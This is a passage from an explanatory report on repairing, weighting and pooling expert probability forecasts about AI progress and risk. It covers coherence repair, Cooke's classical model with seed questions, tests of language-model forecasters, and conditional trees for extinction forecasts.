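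However, which coherent forecast scores better than the original answers depends on the scoring rule. The relative-entropy repair above has a total squared error of 1.762 if the harm comes with rapid progress, slightly worse than the 1.758 of her original answers. The theorem is therefore a reason to make answers coherent, but it doesn't determine which repair to use. It also doesn't show how much accuracy improves, since an expert can be almost coherent and badly wrong.

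### What repair does for whole panels

Finding the nearest coherent answers is hard when there are many events. A direct calculation needs one unknown for every combination of outcomes, or more than a billion for 30 yes-or-no events. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues sped up the calculation by repairing a few related answers at a time. Their algorithm makes the probabilities of two events and their overlap coherent, then cycles through all such groups until the numbers settle. It handled 1,598 forecasts about stocks in about ten seconds on a computer of the time, where the earlier method had taken hours.

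Checking events in small groups can miss a contradiction that involves more events. Suppose an expert gives each of three events a probability of 0.50 and says that no two can happen together. Each pair is coherent, but the three probabilities add up to 1.5, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events can't add up to more than 1.

The tests covered five panels, and each panelist judged 34 simple or compound events. The table gives average Brier scores. "Repaired together" means the algorithm pooled and repaired the whole panel's answers at once.

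| Panel | Original | Each person repaired | Simple average of panel | Repaired together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 MBA students, stocks | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| 31 students, economic indicators | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| 29 fans, a basketball game | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| 36 fans, another game | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| 17 homeowners, house prices and pollution | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

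Repairing each person's answers separately cut the error by 9% to 19%, far more than in the running example, because these people contradicted themselves badly. Repairing the whole panel's answers together gave 3% to 14% less error than a simple average. But answering 50% to every question gives an error of 0.25, and the students who forecast stocks did worse than that even after each student's answers had been made coherent.

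### Correlations that cannot hold together

As the vine example showed, correlations between dates can also contradict one another. Suppose that, for the same three dates, an expert gives a correlation of 0.90 between laptop work and electricians, 0.90 between electricians and factories, and 0 between laptop work and factories. The first two allow only a limited range for the third:

0.90 × 0.90 ± √((1 − 0.90²) × (1 − 0.90²)) = 0.81 ± 0.19,

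or 0.62 to 1.

With more dates, the analyst puts the correlations in a matrix and computes its eigenvalues, which are the variances of certain weighted sums of the quantities. A variance can't be negative, so a negative eigenvalue means that the correlations are impossible. Here the smallest eigenvalue is −0.27. Nearest-matrix repair then replaces the matrix with the valid correlation matrix that requires the smallest total squared change. A computer can find this matrix by repeatedly setting negative eigenvalues to zero and resetting each quantity's correlation with itself to 1. A correction in each round keeps the result as close as possible to the original.

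| | Laptop work and electricians | Electricians and factories | Laptop work and factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Nearest valid matrix | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Smallest change if the first two are right | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Smallest equal change if the third is right | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

The nearest matrix changes all three answers, though the expert may have misjudged only one. If she thought hard about the first two and guessed the third, the second repair would be much better, and the link between laptop work and factories would be strong instead of nearly absent.

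All three repairs also leave the smallest eigenvalue at exactly zero. Under a normal copula, this means that any two of the dates determine the third with certainty, which no expert believes. An analyst can avoid this by requiring every eigenvalue to stay somewhat above zero, though this requires a slightly larger change.

### Giving coherent experts more weight

If incoherent people tend to be less accurate, an analyst can give more weight to people whose answers are more coherent. The classical model bases weights on seed questions, whose answers the analyst can check. Coherence weighting can be used without checkable answers, as long as some of the questions are logically related.

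One common formula gives each expert a weight of e^(−β × d), where d is the distance between her answers and the nearest coherent ones. The analyst chooses β, and a larger β gives less weight to incoherent experts. A perfectly coherent expert has a weight of 1. The expert in the running example, whose distance is 0.023, has a weight of 0.79 if β is 10 and 0.10 if β is 100.

*The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) credits *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd and colleagues, 2008) with showing that such weights improved forecasts of sports and the economy. The 2008 method also lets experts skip questions they don't feel able to answer. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) tested weighting on a far larger scale, with nearly half a million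 estimates by about 16,000 people on events connected with the 2008 US presidential election. It tried two measures of credibility, one based on a person's incoherence and the other on their distance from the consensus. Weighting made the repaired forecasts significantly more accurate than repair alone.

*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski and colleagues, 2013) reported that repair and weighting together improved on a simple average by up to 30%. Collins and colleagues reanalysed data from that work to separate the two effects. The data came from 58 psychology students, who judged four related statements on each of 60 topics. The statements on one topic included "Neil Armstrong was the first man to set foot on the moon", the same claim about Buzz Aldrin, and the claim that it was one of the two. After repairing everyone's answers, Collins and colleagues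 found that weighting reduced the average absolute error by a further 21.4% at best, across many combinations of formula, harshness and group size.

Weighting worked better when the related statements were far apart in the questionnaire, because coherence is then a better sign that someone knows the answer. A student who knows that it was Armstrong will answer 1, 0 and 1 without having to remember earlier answers. A student who is guessing can stay coherent if the statements appear together, but will probably give inconsistent answers if dozens of other questions separate them.

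This explanation suggests that weighting experts by coherence may help less with long-range AI forecasts, since nobody knows whether AI will cause a large harm by 2035. The students' coherence on the other 59 topics was also a poor guide to their accuracy on the remaining one. Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, also found that weighting helped more on the questions used to set the weights than on unrelated ones, although repair always improved accuracy. Their experiment included both forecasts and events with known probabilities. An expert's coherence about AI chips may therefore be a poor guide to her judgement of labour markets.

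Collins and colleagues got larger gains, up to 38.0%, from a task in which 2,858 people worked out probabilities about two species of turtle from statistics they were given. The laws of probability determine the right answers in that task, so answers must be coherent to be correct. However, four participants answered 0.5 to every question, which was perfectly coherent but very inaccurate. Under the weighting that penalized incoherence most, some groups of 100 did worse than groups of 25, because a larger group was more likely to include one of these four, whose answers then counted heavily.

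The same could easily happen in an AI survey. Someone who answers 50% to all four questions in the running example is coherent and would get more weight than the thoughtful expert who made a mistake. Karvetski and colleagues asked extra questions to detect this "fifty–fifty blip". In the moon example, a student who gives 0.5 to Armstrong, to Aldrin and to "one of the two" is incoherent, because the first two should add up to the third. Keeping the weights moderate also protects against this problem.

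### Repair before, after or during pooling

A panel's answers usually need both repair and pooling, and the order of these steps can change the result. In Pettigrew's example, the flu expert Amira gives a probability of 0.5 to a pandemic in 2019 and 0.1 to no pandemic. Benito, another flu expert, gives 0.2 and 0.6. Neither pair adds up to 1. The table shows the pooled probability of a pandemic if the two experts are weighted equally.

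| Pooling and repair | Repair, then pool | Pool, then repair |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic average, least squares | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Arithmetic average, relative entropy | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Geometric average, least squares | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Geometric average, relative entropy | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The geometric average multiplies the n experts' probabilities for each outcome, takes the nth root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Pettigrew proves that it never matters whether an analyst repairs or pools the answers first if they pair arithmetic averaging with least squares, or geometric averaging with relative entropy, provided that the questions cover a set of outcomes of which exactly one must happen. With the other two pairings, the order sometimes matters. An analyst who prefers relative entropy because it protects small risks therefore has a reason to pool geometrically.

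The third option is to do both at once by finding the coherent probabilities with the smallest average distance from all the experts' answers. The coherent approximation principle does this with squared distance. It also works when experts answered different questions, but the result can be hard to interpret.

In the AI Impacts survey, 1,714 people asked about tasks gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, while 774 people asked about occupations gave them only about a 15% chance of being able to do every occupation by then. Least squares makes the two probabilities equal. Both become 32.5% if the two questions count equally, or 39% if each person's answer counts equally. The second figure is higher only because the survey asked more people about tasks. Neither group gave either figure, and a reader who saw only the repaired version would not learn that the groups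 had disagreed.

### Consistency tests on language models

Language models now make forecasts too, and researchers can cheaply ask them thousands of related questions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measures incoherence by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. One of its ten checks tests whether the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1, and another tests whether P(A) × P(B|A) equals P(A and B). The measure penalises the same gap more heavily when probabilities are near 0 or 1, so it suits rare disasters better than squared distance does.

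Models that did worse on the conditional check also tended to have worse Brier scores. The correlation was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so some kinds of coherence are much better signs of accuracy than others. The sample of models was small, and part of the correlation arises because stronger models do better on both measures.

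Paleka and colleagues then built a forecaster that automatically repaired a model's answers. It was more consistent on the checks it used for repair, but not reliably on others, and its forecasts of real events did not reliably improve. This fits the dominance result, which guarantees a lower total error across all the related questions but not a lower error on any particular one.

Newer models still contradict themselves. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found that coherence varies considerably among recent releases. Its experiments with one open model suggest that asking for related forecasts together can make them more coherent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested models both across separate chats and within a single chat. Coherence within a single chat is less impressive, since the model can see its earlier answers and adjust to them.

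A model's answers can also agree with one another and all be wrong. *Probability Contracts* (2026) uses problems with exactly known probabilities to measure this shared error separately from disagreement between the answers. The probabilities of AI developments in 2035 are not known, so researchers can measure only the disagreement now.

### Repair by formula or by the expert

Automatic repair takes little effort, is repeatable, and isn't affected by pressure from a facilitator. It may be the only practical option with thousands of respondents. But it doesn't account for why the answers conflict.

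In the running example, the expert could remove the contradiction by changing a single answer. She could raise P(H) to 0.09 if she had overlooked a route to harm, lower P(H|R) to 0.14 if a vivid scenario had led her to overestimate it, or lower P(R) to 0.11 if she had overestimated the pace of progress. Changing only P(H|not R) would not work, because P(R and H) already exceeds P(H). Least squares makes none of the three single-answer corrections, and it makes its largest proportional cut to P(H|not R), even though an error in that answer alone could not explain the contradiction.

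*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that reasons matter when repairing contradictions, though it studied language models rather than human experts. It compared several ways of reconciling GPT-5.1's forecasts of real events with its answers to related questions. Moving to the nearest consistent forecasts cut the Brier score by 2.8%. A second model, trained to read the forecaster's reasoning as well as its numbers, cut it by 9.3%, while the same method without the reasoning cut it by only 2.7%. When a language model without this training reconsidered the forecasts, it removed every contradiction but made the forecasts 4% less accurate.

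An expert who learns that her answers conflict might reconsider the mechanism linking the developments, or she might just change whichever number is easiest to adjust. The second response makes her answers coherent without making them better informed, as with the students who saw related statements side by side. An analyst can reduce this risk by recording the first answers, showing the expert each way of resolving the conflict, and asking for her reason before she chooses.

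The size of the contradiction is a good guide to which repair method to use. If an expert's two figures for the probability of a harm are 0.050 and 0.052, rounding probably explains the gap and any sensible formula will do. If they are 0.05 and 0.09, and the probability of harm without rapid progress varies sevenfold depending on the formula, the analyst should ask the expert about the contradiction. If she can't be reached, publishing the results of several repairs is more honest than publishing one.

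## How can questions with known answers show whose judgement to trust?

To find out whose judgement is better, which coherence repair can't show, an analyst can ask the experts seed questions. These are questions from the experts' own field whose answers she knows or will soon know. If she wants forecasts of AI revenue in 2030, she might ask about one company's revenue last quarter, a few days before the company publishes it.

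In the late 1980s Roger Cooke developed the classical model, a method for turning experts' results on these questions into weights. Analysts have since used it on nuclear safety, food-borne disease, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat, according to *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020).

### How the classical model scores an expert

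For each question, the expert gives her 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. If her percentiles are accurate, the true value has a 5% chance of falling in each of the two outer intervals and a 45% chance of falling in each of the two middle ones.

Suppose that experts A and B each answer ten seed questions. The table counts the true values that fell in each interval.

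| | Below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

B is badly overconfident. Her 90% intervals should have missed about one true value in ten, and they missed six.

The calibration score measures how serious such a mismatch is. If s is the share of true values in an interval, p is the expected share and N is the number of seeds, the mismatch is

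r = 2N × Σ s × ln(s/p),

where an empty interval adds nothing to the sum. This comes to 1.50 for A and 15.0 for B. For an expert whose percentiles are accurate, r roughly follows a standard statistical curve, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, provided that the seeds are independent. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would do at least as badly by chance. In other words, it is a p-value. A scores 0.68 and B about 0.002.

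Calibration alone would let an expert do well with uselessly wide intervals. If all ten true values had fallen inside A's 90% intervals, five on each side of the median, A would still have scored 0.55. The classical model therefore adds an information score, which rewards narrow intervals. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* gives the details. For each question, the analyst takes the range from the lowest to the highest number among all the experts' percentiles and the true value, then extends it by 10% at each end. If b is the share of this range that an interval takes up, the score is

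information = Σ p × ln(p/b).

Suppose the range runs from 0 to 100. A's percentiles fall at 20, 50 and 80, which gives a score of 0.23, while B's fall at 45, 50 and 55, which gives 1.76. The analyst averages each expert's scores over all the seeds. For quantities that could vary by a factor of ten or more, she can measure the range on a logarithmic scale.

An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information. If A and B have those information scores on average, the weights are as follows.

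| | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.683 | 0.23 | 0.155 | 98% |
| Expert B | 0.0018 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 2% |

B is almost eight times as informative, but A's calibration score is nearly 400 times as high. Calibration scores vary by many powers of ten while information scores change slowly, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by sounding sure. Cooke designed the product of the two scores to work this way.

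The model also gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off, so any cut-off between B's score and A's would leave only A with any weight. The analyst tries the possible cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the pooled distribution the highest product of calibration and information on the seeds. The cut-off is also meant to keep experts honest, because with it an expert gets her best long-run score only by stating the percentiles she believes.

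### Pooling the weighted answers

The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' probabilities. Averaging their percentiles is easier and much more common, but Cooke and colleagues call it "a very common and rather severe mistake". If one expert's 90% interval is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities keeps both original ranges.

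Averaging experts' medians can give a different best guess from averaging their distributions and taking the median of the result. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distribution was close to 200, with or without performance weights.

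Analysts who use yes-or-no seed questions often score each answer separately, for example with the Brier score, and add up the results. Werner and colleagues object that these totals mix calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose an expert gives 90% to half of the events, of which 70% happen, and 10% to the other half, of which 30% happen. Her average Brier score is 0.25, the same as for someone who answers 50% every time. That person is perfectly calibrated, but his answers don't show which events are more likely. Hers do, though they are too extreme, so a risk model could make good use of them after a correction.

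### When one expert gets all the weight

Performance weighting can give one expert all the weight. In the carp study, 11 specialists assessed how Asian carp would affect the fish of Lake Erie and answered 15 seed questions, such as what yellow perch eat. Their calibration scores ranged from 0.000002 to 0.76. The best calibration cut-off excluded everyone except the expert who scored 0.76, although two of the others had a slightly higher product of calibration and information. Removing any one of the ten excluded experts would not have changed the result.

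A government that convenes 11 experts may find it hard to explain why it relied on only one of them. It can answer that all 11 were tested on the same questions. Treating all experts as equally reliable is also a strong assumption, because about three quarters of the 530 experts in the 49 studies that Cooke and colleagues reviewed had calibration scores below 0.05.

### Performance weights against equal weights

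In the carp study, the chosen expert scored 0.65 on the product of calibration and information, while an equally weighted average of the panel scored 0.09. But this comparison is in-sample, because the same 15 questions were used both to choose the expert and to measure the expert's advantage over the average. Robert Clemen was among the critics who objected to such comparisons. A fair test uses some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to score the pooled forecast.

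Early tests of this kind gave mixed results. In 2008, Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, though a smaller one than in-sample. In 2009, they found no significant difference across 40 studies. The 2009 test left out one seed at a time, which puts performance weights at a disadvantage. In the example above, dropping a question that B missed raises her calibration score from 0.0018 to 0.008, while dropping one whose answer fell inside her 90% interval lowers it to 0.0007. B therefore has the most influence in the rounds that test her on a question she missed.

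Eggstaff and colleagues avoided this by training the weights on every possible subset of the seeds. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 45 of 62 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi then examined 49 newer and better documented studies. They set the weights using 80% of the seeds, so with ten seeds they held back two, which can be done in 45 ways. Performance weights did better in 42 of the 49 studies, and their combined score was typically 1.6 times that of equal weights.

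The advantage of performance weights came entirely from narrower distributions. Equal weights were better calibrated on the held-back questions, with an average calibration score of 0.54, compared with 0.43 for performance weights. A user who mainly fears overconfidence could reasonably prefer equal weights.

For best guesses, the simple average of the experts' medians was typically 1.65 times as far from the truth as the median of the performance-weighted distribution. That comparison appears to use the same seeds to set and test the weights. Equal weights don't have this problem, and the simple average was still 1.46 times as far from the truth as the median of the equally weighted distribution. Much of the gain is therefore available without seeds, by asking experts for their uncertainty and averaging their probabilities.

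### Whether the differences between experts are luck

Other critics, including Kevin Wilson and Robert Winkler, have questioned whether an expert's performance on the seed questions is a lasting trait, since she may have been tired or the questions may have happened to suit her. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly redistributing each panel's answers among imaginary experts 1,000 times. If only luck separated the experts, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could account for the differences between experts in about one panel in five.

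Their conclusion that equal weights can't be as good as performance weights goes too far, because experts may differ in skill even when ten or fifteen seed questions are too few to show who is better. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 seed questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

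On this evidence, performance weights usually help when the target questions closely resemble the seed questions. The gain is also larger when at least one expert on the panel is very well calibrated, so an analyst can check the experts' scores before deciding whether to use the weights.

### Scoring judgements about dependence

None of these studies shows who is good at judging how two quantities are related. Testing that requires seed questions about relationships. Werner and colleagues knew of only one score for this, the dependence calibration score of Oswaldo Morales-Nápoles and Daniël Worm. The score is 1 minus the Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap.

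With normal copulas, the analyst needs only the true correlation matrix C and the expert's matrix E:

D = 1 − √(1 − (det C × det E)^(1/4) / √det((C + E)/2)).

Here det is the determinant, which for two quantities is 1 minus the squared correlation. If the true correlation is 0.60, the scores are as follows.

| Expert's correlation | Dependence calibration score |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.94 |
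| 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 |

An expert who answers 0.90 scores lower than one who sees no link at all, although 0.90 is closer to the true value. The scoring is harsh on near-certainty, giving zero to an expert who claims it wrongly, but lenient on experts who ignore dependence, whose 0.75 looks respectable. A score of 0.75 means the same whether the analyst has 20 observations behind the true correlation or 20,000, because the score isn't a p-value. As in the classical model, the analyst can weight experts by their scores and set a cut-off.

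Morales-Nápoles and colleagues applied the score to the Dutch rainfall judgements described earlier, comparing the experts' answers with a Gumbel copula fitted to real measurements. The weighted combination scored better than every individual expert. The experts who were best calibrated on single quantities did not score best on dependence. This is one study on one subject, but it is a reason not to use ordinary seed questions to choose whose conditional probabilities to trust.

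AI revenue in 2030 will have only one value, so analysts would have to use relationships that can be observed many times, such as the correlation between two benchmarks across all the models released in a year. A good score would show that an expert understands how capabilities correlate in today's models, but it would be much weaker evidence that she understands how capabilities, laws and disasters affect one another.

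### Conditional forecasts that nobody can score

The other way to test judgements of dependence is to wait and see whether conditional forecasts come true. In the coherent version of the running example, the expert gives a large harm (H) a probability of 0.10 if rapid progress (R) occurs and 0.033 if it does not. If progress turns out not to be rapid, her 0.10 cannot be tested. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets have the same problem with conditional questions and have to refund everyone's money when the condition fails.

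Asking for both probabilities ensures that one of them will count. It still doesn't test the link, because a colleague who answers 0.033 in both cases gets exactly the same score when R fails. Scoring the whole joint distribution doesn't help either, at least with the logarithmic score, a common proper scoring rule that uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If R fails and no harm occurs, the score is

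log P(not R and not H) = log P(not R) + log P(not H|not R),

and P(H|R) appears nowhere in it.

Only many scored questions can show which of two such probabilities is closer to the truth. If the true probability is 0.10, an analyst needs about 66 scored questions of this kind before the outcomes favour it over 0.033 by 20 to 1 on average. If the conditions hold a quarter of the time, she would have to ask more than 260, because a conditional question can be scored only when its condition holds. Conditions that have roughly even odds and resolve within months leave fewer answers unscored, as do quadrant questions, which always resolve.

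Language models could answer that many questions cheaply. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that models tested by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional ones. Researchers at the institute are also using Freeciv, a *Civilization*-style strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on to see what happens with and without the condition. Nobody can do that with AI progress, and skill at a game may not transfer, but the game is one of the few settings where a forecaster's view of how one event affects another can be checked against a right answer.

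### What could serve as seed questions for AI

A good seed question has a clear answer that no expert knows when she responds but that becomes known soon afterwards. The field of AI offers many candidates, and forecasters have already answered some. Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, compared several forecasts with the results.

| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
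| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Revenue makes a good seed question because somebody has counted it, though the question must say whether it means one month's revenue multiplied by twelve or a full year's total. Benchmark questions also have precise answers, but once models approach 100%, asking about next year's score does little to distinguish between experts.

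The best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon, is less suitable than it looks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a software task by how long it takes a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 80% time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed 80% of the time. In spring 2026, LEAP asked respondents to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 hours for superforecasters and 3 hours for the public.

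The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The public's median was already too low. Panelists who answered in the last three days could have looked up the new record, which would give them an unfair advantage if the question is used as a seed.

METR has since updated its measurements. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. He doesn't give the success rate, so his figure can't be compared directly with the 80%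 forecasts. But if the 80% horizon had doubled at that pace since May, it would have passed 8 hours in October and would reach about 14 hours by the end of the year, four times the experts' median. The median LEAP expert gave the horizon an even chance of reaching 8 hours by 2030.

The time horizon measurements are uncertain enough to change which expert scores best. *Task-Completion Time Horizons* calls figures above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used, and it doesn't cover every leading model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in the human completion times as large as the spread between people moves the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put May's figure anywhere from 1.3 to 7.1 hours. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so it would make a more reliable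 seed question than the horizon.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the 50% horizon for the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40. Less than two months later, as she describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she already thought her forecast much too conservative. But that estimate was so uncertain that its 95% confidence interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, was wider than the range between her 20th and 80th percentiles. A seed question should therefore name the page, the date and the success rate, and ask what estimate will be published there.

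The scale used to score information also matters. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A logarithmic scale treats the two steps as equal because both are tenfold increases.

### Ten AI questions may amount to one

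The classical model treats each seed as independent evidence. AI seeds for the same year are far from independent, since faster progress raises benchmark scores, revenue and time horizons together. In the extreme case, all ten true values always fall in the same interval of the expert's distributions. Her calibration score could then be at most about 0.001, lower than B's, even if all her percentiles were accurate. In one year in twenty, all ten values would fall above her 95th percentiles, and her score would be less than one in a trillion.

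Cooke defends the independence requirement by arguing that users want experts who don't need to learn from the answers as they come in. That suits a panel on fish diets, but it is less fair to an expert who said she was unsure how fast AI would move, and whose joint distribution showed all ten quantities rising or falling together. It would help to choose seed questions that depend on different things, for instance by mixing benchmarks with court rulings, chip exports and reported incidents, and by spreading the questions over several years.

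### From short-term skill to long-term risk

The out-of-sample tests went from one set of seeds to another in the same field and format. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that if something particular to the seeds causes the differences between experts, the results might not extend to the questions the analyst cares about. Seeds and questions of interest differ much more for AI, where the seeds concern next year's benchmark scores and the questions of interest concern disasters in the 2030s or human extinction by 2100.

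Skill at forecasting other subjects may not transfer well to AI. Superforecasters earned their name on questions mostly about geopolitics and world events, and in Todd's comparison they underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts did. But the ranking of the two groups can change. In the spring 2026 LEAP survey, superforecasters expected the 8-hour horizon in 2028 and experts expected it in 2030, which put the superforecasters closer to the trend.

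Weights based on seeds about one subject can also change the forecast for another. In the earlier example, Anna gave rapid progress a probability of 0.10 and a large harm 0.02, while Ben gave them 0.40 and 0.08. With equal weights, the probability of harm is 0.05. Suppose Ben does so much better on seeds about benchmarks and revenue that he gets 98% of the weight. The probability of harm then rises to 0.079, although none of the seeds were about harm. Ben may have been right about progress because he follows the field closely, or because he is always bullish and progress was fast that year, but neither explanation shows that he is good at judging whether AI systems will cause disasters.

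The analyst can limit this by weighting each part of the joint distribution separately. Both forecasters think the two events are independent, so if the analyst replaces the average for progress with Ben's 0.40 but still weights their views on harm equally, the probability of harm stays at 0.05. This is easy to do in a Bayesian network because each event has its own table. But the tables for harm need their own seed questions, and there are none for outcomes that have never happened. The nearest substitutes are questions about smaller events of the same kind, such as the number of serious AI incidents next year, and the analyst must judge how well those events stand in for a catastrophe.

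Short-term results are still useful because some experts base their view of long-term risk on a claim about the next two years, for example that AI will soon run most software projects. If the claim proves false, their view loses that support. Seed questions can test such a claim directly if the expert states it in advance.

### Errors that every expert shares

A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts on the panel. If three experts expect time horizons of 2, 3 and 4 hours and the true figure is 14, weighting can move the pooled forecast towards the least wrong answer, 4 hours, but no higher.

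Forecasts of AI have been close to this situation. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters still gave AI a 5% chance that summer of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

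Forecasters often make the same errors for the same reason. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and that his own forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Other forecasters who read the same charts in the same way would have made the same mistakes, and adding more of these forecasters to a panel would only have made the mistaken forecasts look better supported.

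An analyst could instead correct the whole panel by shifting every forecast according to how far past forecasts fell short. Werner and colleagues note that Bayesian methods of combining experts can allow for known biases, whereas weighted averages are simpler and more robust. But a correction works only while the bias lasts, and only for the quantities that have it. Most forecasters, Todd included, rightly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Todd also says he had fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and became more accurate afterwards. His median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may even prove too high. Doubling all his forecasts would have improved his 32% forecast for FrontierMath but probably made his revenue forecast worse.

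## What do experts say about AI risk if earlier events occur?

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction by 2100 soon enough to learn from the result, but forecasters can say now which earlier events would change their forecast and by how much. We will know by 2030 whether many of those events happened. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP surveys, collected these judgments mostly in 2022 and 2023, and *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network in which a few yes-or-no events each make one final outcome more or less likely.

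### From interviews to 75 questions

The institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave the probability that AI will cause human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, by 2100. The interviewer then asked for an event that would raise this probability a lot and was at least 10% likely to happen, usually by 2030, before asking for later events. Interviewees could win $1,000 if their ideas led to one of the most valuable questions.

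Staff turned the ideas into 75 questions with precise criteria. For example, one expert worried about a "warning shot" in which AI takes away many people's control over their own lives. The resulting question resolves as yes if, by 2030, AI systems keep at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from voting in a national election, freeze the assets of 1% of its population for over a year, or cause one of several similar harms.

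Eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each question, which helped the institute choose a shorter list. They then spent about 20 minutes on each of 13 interview questions and ten popular questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts took a shorter survey with a random selection of questions, so each question has only four to six expert answers. On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%. All the superforecasters were sceptical of the risk and all the experts were concerned about it, so the study can't show whether the two groups differ because of expertise, forecasting skill or how the institute found them.

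### Value of information

For each question, forecasters gave the probability of the event (C) and the probability of extinction (U) if it occurs. The study ranked the questions by value of information (VOI), which measures how much the answer would reduce a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction on average. In the form given by Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, the formula is

VOI = h(P(U)) − P(C) × h(P(U|C)) − P(not C) × h(P(U|not C)),

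where h(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event, measured in bits. It is 0 when the forecaster is certain and 1 when she gives the event 50%.

In the running example, the final outcome is a large harm by 2035 and the earlier event is rapid progress by 2030. The expert's coherent answers give the following entropies.

| | Probability of harm | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
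| Now | 0.05 | 0.286 |
| If progress is rapid (probability 0.25) | 0.10 | 0.469 |
| If progress is not rapid (probability 0.75) | 0.033 | 0.211 |

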